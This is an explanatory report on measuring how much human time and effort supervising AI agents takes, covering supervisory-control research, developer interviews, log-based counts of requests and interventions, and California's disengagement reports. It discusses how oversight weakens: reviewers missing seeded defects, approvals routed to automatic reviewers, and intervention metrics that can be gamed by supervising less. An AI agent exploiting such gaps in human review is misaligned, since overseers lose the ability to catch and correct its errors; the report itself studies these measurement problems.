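# Measuring the burden of supervising AI agents

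## What supervising an agent involves and what the burden consists of

An AI agent is a system that takes a series of actions with tools to reach a goal a person has set. The tools are mostly ordinary software, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. A coding agent might receive a two-sentence description of a bug, search a large codebase for the cause, edit several files, run the tests and return a finished change half an hour later. A program that only completes the line a programmer is typing is not an agent in this sense.

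An agent works out its steps as it goes, from the goal, its observations and the tools it has. Earlier software such as an automated trading system could also run for hours unattended, but people wrote down its strategy before it started. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, writes that "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal". Nobody can review all of an agent's possible behaviour beforehand, so someone, usually the user, has to watch it work or check the result afterwards. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that the same person is then trying both to get a job done and to catch the agent's mistakes.

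*Oversight burden* means all the time and mental effort people spend briefing, watching, answering, reviewing and correcting an agent. If an agent does four hours of someone's work but takes that person three hours to supervise, it saves them one hour.

### Where the question comes from

Engineers faced this problem in power stations and cockpits long before AI agents existed, and they called the human side of it supervisory control. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) defines the term: a person sets the starting conditions for a computer, adjusts it from time to time and receives information from it, while the computer handles the moment-to-moment control. The name comes from an analogy with managing staff, in which a supervisor gives general directives and subordinates turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. The supervisor's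 work is a cycle of five steps: plan, instruct, monitor, intervene when necessary, and learn from the result to plan better.

Sheridan and Hennessy also noted that one supervisor can serve many automated systems at once. Three terms describe the limits on this. *Neglect time* is how long an agent can work acceptably without human attention. *Interaction time* is how long a person must attend to an agent before it can be left alone again. *Fan-out* is the number of agents one person can keep working at an acceptable standard. Trust affects all three. An operator who distrusts a system, rightly or not, spends extra time checking it and beyond some point would rather do the job by hand.

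*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), the classic paper on what goes wrong when people supervise automation, discusses process plants and flight decks. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. Both tasks are difficult. Even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. The longer people watch for rare events, the worse they get at detecting them, which is called the *vigilance decrement*. Taking over requires a mental picture of what the plant is doing. Operators who ran plants by hand used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build this picture, but an operator who has only been monitoring doesn't have it when the alarm sounds.

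Bainbridge identifies another problem, which closer attention can't solve. A company installs a computer because it decides better or faster than the operator, then asks the operator to check its decisions. The operator can judge only whether the results look acceptable. The paper's last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may require the most operator training, because unused skills fade.

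Not all of this carries over to AI agents. A reactor fault may leave an operator only seconds to respond, but a draft report or a proposed code change can wait until someone has time to read it. The takeover problem is therefore milder for agents, at least where they cannot delete or send anything irreversibly. The difficulties of monitoring, and of checking work one did not do, apply to agents almost in full.

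### The work in order, from briefing to correction

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) describes how people supervise present-day agents. It draws on interviews in July and August 2025 with 17 developers, 12 of whom used agents daily, about what they did before, during and after an agent's run. Their oversight work took four forms: setting limits on the agent in advance (a priori control), working out a plan with it (co-planning), watching it run (real-time monitoring) and checking what it delivered (post hoc review). The first two took place before the agent began executing the task, so a view of oversight as only watching and checking would leave them out.

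A priori control is the setup that stays in place across tasks and limits what an agent may do. One developer kept a file of base instructions in the project and described it as the most important asset, always under revision. Another maintained a list of things the agent must never delete. Others kept the default settings. Little of this effort belongs to any single task, so measuring time only from when the person types a request will leave it out.

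The supervisor then briefs the agent on the task and often agrees on a plan with it, which Dhanorkar and colleagues call co-planning. Developers had the agent draft a plan, questioned it, split the job into small pieces that they could test separately, and sometimes wrote the crucial lines of code themselves to show what they wanted. One had found from experience that an agent left to fill the gaps would make an important technical decision in one part of a project, then forget it hours later and decide differently elsewhere. It is hard to know how much detail is enough. Another developer admitted to telling the agent that the code should be in Python, which any colleague would have known.

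People put effort into planning to reduce the work that comes later. Loosmore (2026) formalizes this idea in *Leverage Laws*, arguing that every task requires a certain amount of information to pass between person and agent, and that whatever the person leaves out of the planning leads to questions during the run or problems at review. This is plausible and fits the interviews. But Loosmore offers no measurements, and lists as an open problem whether providing the information early takes less effort than providing it later.

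Once the agent was running, the developers seldom watched it. Most never read its reasoning unprompted. The developers noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as a run taking abnormally long. The authors suspect they watched so little because the tasks were small and the agents finished quickly. The finding may therefore not hold for people who hand over a day's work at a time. It may also not hold elsewhere, since 12 of the 17 developers worked for one company.

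A running agent can still require a person's attention. A *request* occurs when the agent stops to ask a person for approval ("may I run this command?") or for the answer to a question. An *interruption* is the break that a request causes in the person's other work. People who receive many approval requests tend to pay less attention to each, a decline known as *approval fatigue*. An *intervention* occurs when a person stops or redirects a running agent without having been asked. Published terminology is inconsistent, because some sources call an intervention an "interrupt" and Loosmore uses that word for time spent resolving an agent's questions. Here, "interruption" refers only to the break in a person's work.

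Intervening can take more work than pressing stop. One developer found that an agent given new directions halfway through a task did not get back on track. The only fix was to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start over, so intervening also meant briefing the agent a second time.

The developers talked about review more than any other form of oversight. They read the changed lines, ran tests, or had another model judge the output. They reviewed more carefully when the stakes were higher. One read and approved every line, because colleagues would make decisions that relied on someone knowing exactly how the code worked. Another, who was building throwaway demonstrations, was content to let the agent "run wild". Several found agent-written code slow to understand. One compared it to reading another person's handwriting, and another spent quite some time working out how to change a font size.

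A *correction* occurs when a person changes, redoes or sends back work the agent has delivered. Sending work back restarts the review, because the agent may have changed other things while fixing the fault. Developers felt they had to reread all of the work.

To cope, the developers took shortcuts. They treated the agreed plan as a faithful account of what the agent had done, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed, and deferred to the agent on unfamiliar technology. Dhanorkar and colleagues reasonably regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, but each one lowers the burden without improving the agent.

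### Five roles for the user

How much of this work happens during the run depends on the agent's autonomy. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and grades it by the role left to the user. The paper illustrates the scale with a single request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

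| User's role | Division of work | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user plans and drives; the agent helps when called on | The user searches for reports and opens datasets; the agent suggests queries and summarises on demand |
| Collaborator | Both plan and carry out tasks; the user can take over at any time | The agent reads and summarises; the user keeps the hypotheses and the data analysis |
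| Consultant | The agent leads and asks for guidance; the user cannot take the work over | The agent asks which literature to explore further and checks its references with the user |
| Approver | The agent decides; the user clears blockers and signs off consequential actions | The agent asks for a login or access key and has its chosen report format confirmed |
| Observer | The agent does everything; the user can read logs and switch it off | The agent delivers a finished report |

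The model, the tools and the request are the same in every row. On this account, autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very able agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, and a mediocre one can have a lot when doing simple, well-defined work.

This complicates measuring burden, because moving an agent up the scale removes requests by definition, regardless of how the quality of its work changes. An observer who is responsible for the finished report must still read it and check whether it is right, which may be harder because they took no part in producing it.

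### Burden, effectiveness and success rate

The burden of supervision, the effectiveness of the oversight and the agent's success rate can each change while the other two stay the same, though they are easy to confuse. The burden is the time and effort that supervision takes. The usual measure of effectiveness is the *detection rate*, the share of real errors or dangerous actions that a reviewer catches. The agent's success rate is the share of tasks it gets right without help.

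*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) separates the first two with a *seeded-error test*, which puts known errors into the stream a reviewer sees and counts how many the reviewer catches. Thirty-six people each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not reveal. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality, but participants resolved the hidden defect in only 28 of the 71 such tasks with a usable outcome. They spent an average of 5.8 minutes on the tasks where they missed the defect and 10.8 minutes on those where they resolved it.

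Measured by time alone, supervision would seem less burdensome when participants missed the defect. The agent's code was wrong every time, so better agent performance cannot explain the shorter times. In 34 of the 43 misses, participants were still confident in the solution, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. The five-minute gap does overstate the difference in checking time, since a person who finds a defect must also spend time fixing it. Defects were also much harder to find in some tasks than in others, with resolution rates from 8% to 75%. Even with these caveats, time spent does not by itself indicate good supervision.

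The burden can also fall because the agent has improved. In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported on its own staff's use of its coding agent, Claude Code. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on the staff's most challenging tasks doubled. This suggests that a better agent needed less steering, although the first figure is an average over sessions, the second covers only hard tasks, and neither measures how many errors the staff let through.

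A low burden can mean that the agent is good or that the supervisor has stopped looking. The success rate alone is also not enough to determine the burden. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) discusses an evaluation called *READY*, in which two systems only 0.3 points apart in unaided accuracy had *review rates* (the share of an agent's cases that are sent to a person) of 39.2% and 29.6% when both had to reach the same reliability.

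Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation", which fixes the required quality and measures the least human involvement an agent needs to reach it. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it scores below a chosen pass mark, it tries again with a person who only approves or rejects, then with one who also gives advice, and so on until it passes. Knowing the minimum involvement needed is much more informative than knowing how much happened to occur.

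### An accounting rule

Adding up the burden requires a common unit, and minutes are the obvious one. For a single task:

*Burden* = Σ (*count of each kind of event* × *minutes it takes*) + (*interruptions* × *recovery minutes*)

The events are briefings, requests, interventions, reviews, corrections and any periods of watching the agent. To avoid double counting, planning with the agent counts as part of the briefing, and rereading work after a fix counts as part of the correction. Time spent on set-up that serves several tasks has to be spread across them. The last term covers the *resumption lag*, the time between the end of an interruption and the first useful step back in the interrupted task. Interruptions are counted separately from requests because a request doesn't interrupt anything if it arrives while the person is idle or waits in a queue until a convenient moment.

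The most similar published measure is the ratio in Loosmore, which divides the human work an agent displaces by the human time spent on planning, mid-run questions and review. The formula assumes the task succeeds, so it has no term for corrections. It accounts for switching attention by applying a multiplier to each exchange, whereas the rule above counts recovery time separately, in minutes.

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Avatar Intelligence*, define the burden quite differently, as a weighted index:

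*H* = *w*₁ × *intervention frequency* + *w*₂ × *supervision time* + *w*₃ × *complexity of decisions* + *w*₄ × *accountability load*

They divide *H* by the same index for a person doing the task with no agent. A result of 0 means that the agent needs no oversight, and anything above 1 means that it creates more human work than it removes. They score the value of the agent's output separately, then subtract the burden multiplied by a further weight. The comparison with unaided work is useful, and it can be made just as well in minutes. But the index counts the time spent on interventions twice, under frequency and again under supervision time, and two evaluators who choose different weights will report different burdens for the same work. Its advantage over minutes is that it includes difficulty. Approving a spelling fix and approving the deletion of a database can take the same number of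 minutes, so mental effort needs to be measured separately.

In a hypothetical example of this rule, a software team of four people, each working eight hours a day, gives agents 40 tasks a day.

| Event | Per task | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| Briefing | 1 | 40 |
| Request | 3 | 120 |
| Intervention | 0.5 | 20 |
| Review | 1 | 40 |
| Correction | 0.3 | 12 |

That makes 232 events a day, or 58 for each person, about one every eight minutes. The team has 32 working hours a day, or 48 minutes per task. If the burden exceeds 48 minutes per task, four people cannot supervise all 40 tasks, even if they do nothing else. Handling each request one minute faster would save three minutes per task, or two hours a day across the team. To save as much time on corrections, the team would have to spend ten fewer minutes on each one.

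## Counting requests, interventions and corrections

The accounting rule requires a count of each kind of event. Most of these counts can come from the agent's log, its software's time-stamped record of prompts, actions and permission decisions. Whoever is measuring has to sort the log entries into requests, interventions and corrections, and small differences in the sorting can change the totals a great deal.

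### From log entries to events

Claude Code logs each time the agent is granted or refused permission to use a tool, and labels the entry with who or what decided. Anthropic's *Monitoring usage*, the manual for these logs, defines six labels.

| Label | What happened | Request to a person? |
|---|---|---|
| config | Settings or a saved rule decided | No |
| hook | A script that the user or company installed decided | No |
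| user_temporary | The user said yes, once or for the session | Yes |
| user_permanent | The user said yes and "don't ask again" | Yes |
| user_reject | The user said no | Yes |
| user_abort | The user dismissed the prompt without answering | Yes |

A count of all permission decisions would greatly overstate how often the agent asked someone for permission, because it would include every action that the settings allowed automatically. Even a "user" label doesn't always mean that the user made a decision. In an ordinary interactive session, "user_permanent" appears once, and later actions under the same rule appear as "config". But when a developer runs Claude Code from a script, the later actions keep the "user_permanent" label although the agent asked nobody. Before version 2.1.216, the software also recorded some prompts that had failed for technical reasons as refusals by the user, so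 a team that updated could see recorded refusals fall without anyone behaving differently.

The permission settings probably matter more than any of this. Claude Code asks by default before it runs commands or modifies files, but users can confine it to an isolated sandbox or turn the prompts off, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* describes a setting in Codex, the company's coding agent, that sends eligible approval requests to an automatic reviewer instead of the user. Each of these changes reduces the number of requests that reach the user without changing the agent, so a request count means little without the permission settings. Claude Code logs each change of permission mode, so a team can count requests by mode.

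An agent's questions are requests too. Claude Code has a tool for asking the user multiple-choice questions, and its uses are easy to count. But an agent can also end a message with a question, and a person or a language model has to read the message to find it.

If the agent was waiting for an answer when the person acted, the person was responding to a request, even if they responded by pressing stop. If it wasn't waiting, the person was intervening. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In 14.7% of the turns that users cut short, the agent's last action was to present a finished plan and ask to start work. These are refused requests, but the usual software marker for a user's stop includes them. A message that redirects the agent without stopping it is an intervention but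 leaves no stop marker, so counting these interventions requires looking for messages that arrived during a run. Counting prompts won't work, since Claude Code also logs a "user prompt" on turns it starts by itself.

A team should write down whatever counting rule it adopts. *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026), a small study, does so. It reports 29 user interventions, between 1 and 11 per program. These included 10 that clarified the task, 6 that corrected an agent that had gone off track, and 3 restarts after timeouts or token limits. The total excludes four other quick recoveries, such as restarting an agent that had hung. A second agent also stood in for the user and dealt with common problems before they reached a person. The total is clear only because the study explains these choices. Another team could have counted 26 interventions in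 the same runs by leaving out the three restarts, or 33 by including the four quick recoveries.

### Finding corrections after delivery

Corrections are harder to count because many happen outside the log. A developer can fix a line in an editor or throw away the agent's work without telling the agent.

One method is to read what the user writes next. Baumann and colleagues had a language model sort users' messages into corrections (the user redirects the agent or supplies missing information), rejections ("undo that"), failure reports ("it's still crashing") and messages with no pushback. In the Claude Code sessions, users pushed back after about 46% of prompts. That figure is rough, since the model agreed with the human verdict on whether a message contained pushback in 79 of 100 test messages. The categories also include users who changed their minds through no fault of the agent, and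 many of the messages came in the middle of a job, so the share of finished work that needs correcting could be much lower.

The other method compares what the agent delivered with what people kept. Baumann and colleagues replayed every file edit in order, tagged each line the agent had written, and looked for those lines in the code that the developer finally committed (saved to the project's history). Of the agents' lines, 59.4% survived and people deleted 29.8%. In a hand check of 100 deletions, the deleted code did not reappear in any form in 92 cases, so most of it was discarded. Counting changed lines does not give the number of corrections, because deleting 200 lines at once is one correction, and so is changing a single character. The same comparison works for a report or a spreadsheet if the team keeps the delivered version.

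Both methods miss the worst cases. A developer who abandons an agent's work completely never commits it, so the session never enters the *SWE-chat* data. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if a further 20% of sessions had been abandoned and scored zero, the average success rating would fall from 73.2 to 58.6 out of 100. A team measuring its own agents can avoid the problem by starting from the list of tasks it assigned rather than the results it kept.

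Teams find some faults only weeks later. Claude Code can log the identifier of each commit the agent makes, which lets a team connect a later repair to the original task. The team should follow every task for the same length of time, say 30 days, or older work will look worse because people have had longer to find its faults.

The illustrative team would count 120 requests a day by adding the agents' questions to only those permission decisions that a person made. It would also count 20 interventions, in which someone stopped or redirected an agent that was not waiting for an answer. Each of the 40 tasks produces one delivery to review, and 12 of those deliveries need a correction. The 40 reviews are the least certain of the four counts, because agents' logs usually don't record whether a person opened the work and read it.

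### Choosing the denominator

Twenty interventions a day may be many or few, depending on how much work the agents did. The count can be divided by turns, sessions, tasks, hours of agent work or accepted results. In the invented figures below, two agents attempt the same 100 tasks.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions | 50 | 40 |
| Turns | 1,000 | 400 |
| Sessions | 200 | 100 |
| Agent-hours | 40 | 80 |
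| Accepted results | 80 | 50 |
| **Interventions per turn** | **0.05** | 0.10 |
| **Per session** | **0.25** | 0.40 |
| **Per task** | 0.50 | **0.40** |
| **Per agent-hour** | 1.25 | **0.50** |
| **Per accepted result** | **0.63** | 0.80 |

The lower rate in each row is in bold. Agent A needs half as many interventions as B per turn but two and a half times as many per hour, and both comparisons are correct.

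Turns are the easiest unit to get from a log and perhaps the most misleading. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which analyzes Claude Code logs, defines a turn as a stretch of agent work bounded by human input. An agent that keeps asking questions has more turns, so its interventions per turn fall even though it demands more attention. Jellyfish Research groups turns into sessions before it studies supervision, because productivity figures match sessions better. But users decide when a session ends. One developer may keep a session open for days, while another clears the conversation after every task, which starts a new session in Claude Code.

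Interventions per agent-hour are useful for planning a supervisor's day, because they show how often a running agent will need attention. But the measure makes faster models look worse, because a model that does the same work in half the time with the same number of interventions has twice as many per hour.

Accepted results are the best denominator for comparing two agents, because attention spent on work that nobody could use then counts against the agent. But a careless reviewer accepts more results, which improves the figure. Dividing by tasks avoids this problem because the team fixes the number of tasks beforehand. A sensible report would give both figures, along with the permission settings, and would compare agents only on the same tasks.

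### Anthropic's study of Claude Code

The best-known counts of this kind are in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). It draws on millions of interactions from Claude Code and from Anthropic's public API, through which other companies build on its models. The Claude Code data includes complete sessions, but only for one product that people use almost entirely for programming. The API data covers a wider range of uses, but consists of single actions that Anthropic could not join into sessions. For privacy reasons, no one read the conversations, and Claude classified them instead.

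The study defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions. It times a turn from when Claude starts working until it finishes, it asks a question, or the user stops it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest turns, at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Most turns in the study were therefore far too short for users to walk away while Claude worked.

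Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full auto-approval, meaning without asking permission for any action, in about 20% of sessions. Users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also intervened more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% among users with about 10 sessions.

People who give the agent more freedom also stop it more often, which Anthropic attributes to a different way of supervising. A user who approves every action can refuse a bad one before it happens and rarely needs to stop anything. A user who has turned approvals off can prevent the same action only by stepping in while the agent is working. The log records the same objection as a refused request in the first case and an intervention in the second. Finding out whether experienced users object more often overall would require adding refusals to interventions, but the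 study does not report refusals.

Longer jobs could produce the same rise. If one action in a hundred needed redirecting and users always noticed, they would step in during about 5% of five-action turns and about 9% of nine-action turns. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may be taking on harder tasks. Experienced users may also have differed from other users from the start. The auto-approval figures cover only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day, including weekends.

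Anthropic takes the rise in interventions as a sign of "active monitoring". The rise is some, though not very strong, evidence that experienced users are still paying attention. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even these users leave more than 90% of turns alone, and the study can't show how many of those turns needed intervention.

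The study also found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users intervened, and for different reasons. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people stopped Claude | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To let the user pick between approaches | 35% | To fill in technical details or put Claude right | 32% |
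| To collect test output or other diagnostics | 21% | Claude had stalled, was too slow or was overdoing it | 17% |
| To pin down an unclear request | 13% | They could carry on without more help | 7% |
| To obtain a login or access it lacked | 12% | They preferred to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To ask permission for an action | 11% | They now wanted something different | 5% |

At least 14% of the interventions, those in the third and fourth rows, were not complaints about the work, so a team that treats every intervention as an agent error will overcount errors.

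Baumann and colleagues found the opposite order in their Claude Code sessions. The agent stopped to ask in about 3% of turns, and users intervened in 4.5%. The intervention rate is close to Anthropic's, which is reassuring because the log records stops clearly. The two studies differ on how often the agent asks questions. Baumann and colleagues appear to count uses of the special question tool, while Anthropic had Claude judge why each turn had ended, which would also catch questions in ordinary prose. That could account for much of the gap, although the two groups of users also differ. The developers in *SWE-chat* work on public projects, and about 16% of the sessions come from the company that makes the logging tool. It isn't yet safe to say whether agents stop to ask more often than users intervene.

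Interventions per session among Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, although more experienced users intervene more often per turn. The two findings are compatible, because the first is per session and follows a group over time, while the second is per turn and compares users with different amounts of practice. They may also count different things. Anthropic doesn't define "human interventions" for the staff figure, which probably includes ordinary messages that redirected the agent. If it counted only stops, and staff stopped Claude in 9% of turns, 5.4 stops would take 60 turns, but *SWE-chat* sessions average about 13 prompts.

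Claude judged that a person was involved in some way in 87% of public API actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. These are upper limits, because hand checks showed that Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none.

Anthropic's logs cover only agents built on its own models. They do not show whether a developer later read the code in an editor or a customer's staff checked the results before use, so a session with no interventions may have had a thorough review or none. Claude Code also asks for approval by default, so some of the shift towards auto-approval may be people finding the setting they already wanted. Most importantly, the study did not measure the errors that users missed. Anthropic may well be right in concluding that rules requiring approval of every action would create friction "without necessarily producing safety benefits", but event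 counts can't establish this.

### California's disengagement reports

Regulators have previously tried to judge machines by how often people take over from them. Until April 2026, California required companies testing self-driving cars on its roads to report each year how many miles the cars had driven themselves and how many times they had "disengaged". Newspapers and companies could divide one number by the other to rank competitors. Claims Journal (2020) called the reports the only standardized measure of the technology, but noted that the companies doubted the measure's value. In the last reporting year, which ended in November 2025, permit holders logged more than 9 million test miles.

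The reporting rules were the first source of distortion. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), the legal definition covered a detected failure of the technology and any situation where safety required the test driver to take control. Whether safety required a takeover was a matter of judgement, and the companies reported on themselves. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) later described the rule more broadly in its *Final Statement of Reasons*, as covering any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones. A company that told its drivers to take over at the slightest doubt would look worse than one that told them to wait. Companies also had little guidance on how to describe the causes, according to the law firm Fenwick's *Autonomous Vehicle Reporting Data Is Driving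 AV Innovation Right Off the Road*.

Route choice had a similar effect, because a mile of empty freeway counted the same as a mile of city traffic. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith, quoted in Stanford CIS's *Everyone hates California's self-driving car reports*, said a company could look good by driving "a ton of easy freeway miles" in California and doing its real testing elsewhere. The reported miles also left out commercial service, so a system's miles dropped out of the statistics once it was good enough to carry paying passengers. Reported miles fell from 9.1 million in 2023 to 4.5 million in 2024, and the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* gives Waymo's move from testing to deployment as the likely reason.

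Publishing the ranking gave companies a reason to keep the number down, and the easiest way to do that is to take over less often. Brad Templeton argued in *California Is Collecting the 2019 Robocar Disengagement Reports. It Should Stop* (2019) that the reports were pushing companies towards unsafe practices. The critics quoted here show that the incentive existed, but not how often companies acted on it. The DMV ended the reports in April 2026, saying they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies had asked for a narrower measure, so the change suited them too.

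Most of these faults carry over to AI agents. Permission settings and log labels affect the count, as the reporting rules did. Easy tasks can lower it, as easy roads did. In *SWE-chat*, pushback reached 74% of prompts for work on user interfaces and was much lower for some other topics. If a manager rewards a low intervention rate, staff can lower the rate by letting agents continue. This incentive may be even more dangerous with AI agents, because a fault in a financial model can go unnoticed for months, while a test driver who fails to take over may crash within seconds.

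Teams can at least avoid the route problem when they compare agents, because they can give two agents the same tasks from the same starting point. This isn't possible with cars, which never meet exactly the same traffic. A company's logs also record events automatically, so they depend less on what staff choose to report, although someone still has to decide how to define those events.

California's replacement measures suggest another improvement. Companies must now report takeovers caused by a system failure, cars stuck in a traffic lane until a person moves them, hard braking during tests, and total miles, including those in commercial service. Most of these depend on what the car did, whereas disengagements depended largely on how cautious the driver was. For agents, the equivalents would be delivered work that someone later reversed, runs that stalled until a person stepped in, and damaging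 actions that someone had to undo. A team could count these alongside interventions. If interventions fall while reversals rise, the likely reason is that people are supervising less, even though the agents still need supervision.

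## Measuring the hours supervision takes

To turn its event counts into hours, the team needs to know how many minutes of a person's attention each kind of event takes. Suppose an agent works for 40 minutes, waits 50 minutes for its user to come back from lunch, and then gets 10 minutes of review. The session lasted 100 minutes, but only the 10 minutes of review count toward the burden.

| Method | What it captures | What it misses |
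|---|---|---|
| Log timestamps | When the agent started and stopped, and when a person typed | Reading outside the tool; whether the person was at the desk |
| Labelled screen recordings | Everything on the screen, sorted by activity | Thinking, conversations, work on another device |
| Diaries | The minutes a person notes down after each task | Short events such as approvals, which people forget or round up |
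| Surveys | The hours people remember over a week or longer | Whatever people misremember or never noticed |

### Log timestamps

Timestamps take almost no extra work to collect, because the team already has them from counting events, but the gaps between them are hard to interpret. If an agent finishes at 10:00 and the user's next message arrives at 10:25, the user may have spent all 25 minutes reading the work or been away for 24 of them.

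METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its staff and counted every ten-minute window in which the person typed at least one message. In the example, the 10:25 message would add ten minutes, while a rule that counted every gap of up to half an hour would add 25. METR counted a window only once when someone was active in several sessions, since otherwise a person steering three agents for ten minutes would seem to have worked for thirty.

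This rule can overstate or understate the time spent on supervision. It counts a one-word reply as a whole window if nothing else happens in that window, and it does not count half an hour spent reading a change in a separate editor. In the illustrative team, each person answers 30 requests a day. At two minutes each, that is one hour of work, but the rule would record five hours if every answer were a typed message in a separate window.

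In a log, an agent can also seem to need a person when it is waiting for something else. In *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, Blahunka (2026) accounted for every second of a 14.6-hour night in which agents built 11 features for a phone app, with other AI agents as the reviewers and manager. The model was working for 26% of the time. Test runs of the app's interface and checks in a phone simulator took up two thirds of the night. Blahunka needed explicit rules to categorize the time, such as which activity to count when two overlapped, and still expects about 10% of it to be in the wrong category.

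Logs of the team's wider work can also count waiting time as work. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites telemetry from the analytics company Faros AI in which the time taken to review code changes grew several times faster than individual developers' gains. The data covers 22,000 developers, so the trend deserves attention. But review time is commonly measured from the request for a review to its approval. If it was measured that way here, a change that waited two days in a queue and took ten minutes to read would have a two-day review time.

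Dashboards that track only use of the AI tool err in the opposite direction, because they leave out the time people spend checking its output. rawveg's *Botsitting* gives the example of a 20-minute task that becomes five minutes of generation and fifteen of checking. The dashboard records five minutes, although the person has saved no time.

### Recordings and diaries in METR's 2025 trial

A screen recording can show whether someone was writing a prompt, waiting for a reply or reading the result. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) collected such recordings during a randomized trial at METR, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The trial randomly allowed or prohibited AI use on each task.

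The researchers labelled 143 hours of video by hand, in steps of about ten seconds, to compare how developers divided their time with and without AI. This took more than 50,000 steps and covered only 29% of the working hours, which suggests why few teams would record everyone all the time. A sample of days is enough to estimate how long a typical request or review takes. Even in a good recording, a still screen looks much the same whether the person is thinking hard about the code or has left the room.

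The trial's main result came from developers' own reports of how long they had spent on each task, including any changes after a colleague's review. By these reports, tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. Yet after the study, the same developers estimated that AI had cut their times by 20%.

This is a good reason to ask people to report minutes for each task. It is weaker evidence against surveys in general, because the developers' final estimate required them to imagine doing the same work without AI. People can more easily say how long they spent checking an agent's work yesterday, though they can get that wrong too.

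The slowdown itself is now mostly of historical interest. The developers mainly used the Cursor code editor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, models far weaker than those available in late 2026. *Vibe Coding* reports that METR's February 2026 follow-up found a much weaker effect among newly recruited developers than in the original group, and that METR warned of selection effects and called this "very weak evidence". METR has found such trials harder to run because participants now lose more by working without AI.

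METR tried transcripts as a cheaper alternative. It had a language model estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each successful piece of work, then divided that estimate by the time measured from the ten-minute windows. By this measure, the seven staff members were between 1.5 and 13 times faster on the tasks they did with Claude Code. METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound on the real gain, partly because people use agents for work they would otherwise have skipped. Counting time spent reading outside the tool would lower the figures further. If the windows captured only half of the time someone spent, a tenfold time saving would shrink to fivefold.

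Several staff members estimated their own time savings at the end of the day, and all their estimates were lower than the calculated ones. In the 2025 trial, by contrast, people's impressions were too favourable, so a team can't apply a standard correction to its survey results. METR suspects that the 2025 trial understated AI's potential, because it assigned work one task at a time and people can now run several agents at once.

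### The "botsitting" survey

Surveys can reach thousands of people in many occupations, which the other methods rarely do. The most quoted survey on supervising AI, the Work AI Index, found that office workers spend 6.4 hours a week "botsitting". It was announced in Glean's *Workers Say AI Saves 11 Hours a Week* (2026). Glean, which sells AI software to companies, sponsored the survey through its Work AI Institute and worked with university researchers. The survey covered 6,000 full-time workers in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia who do most of their work on a computer or with digital tools.

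Respondents said that AI saved them about 11 hours a week. According to rawveg, they spent 6.4 hours a week giving the AI context, supervising its output, debugging its mistakes and cleaning up afterwards. That is 58% of the reported saving, and would leave a net gain of 4.6 hours.

The subtraction works only if the 11 hours are a gross figure. Glean's *The hidden work of making AI usable* treats them that way, describing more than half of the saved time as returning in another form. But respondents may have already deducted checking time when they estimated how much time AI saves, and subtracting it again would count it twice. The survey also covers workplace AI in general, so the subtracted time includes rewording questions to a chatbot as well as supervising agents.

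Glean also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells workplace AI. In its press release, it attributes the lost time to AI tools that lack context about the user's work, a problem it can offer to solve. The survey is reasonable evidence that many workers notice a substantial checking burden, but the 6.4-hour figure is too uncertain to use in planning a team's week.

### Agent hours and waiting time at Anthropic

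*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) combined company-wide usage records with staff surveys, calendars and interviews. By August 2026, agents in interactive sessions were working six hours for every hour employees worked. In the research organisation the ratio was 19 to 1, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary that sets out the report's definitions.

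Employee hours in this ratio are the number of staff multiplied by 40 hours a week. Agent hours cover sessions that employees started themselves, including the time of any subagents, which an agent launches to work on parts of a task. An employee whose agent runs five subagents for an hour can add five or more agent hours. The ratio excludes waits of over 30 minutes and fleets of agents that run without an employee directing them.

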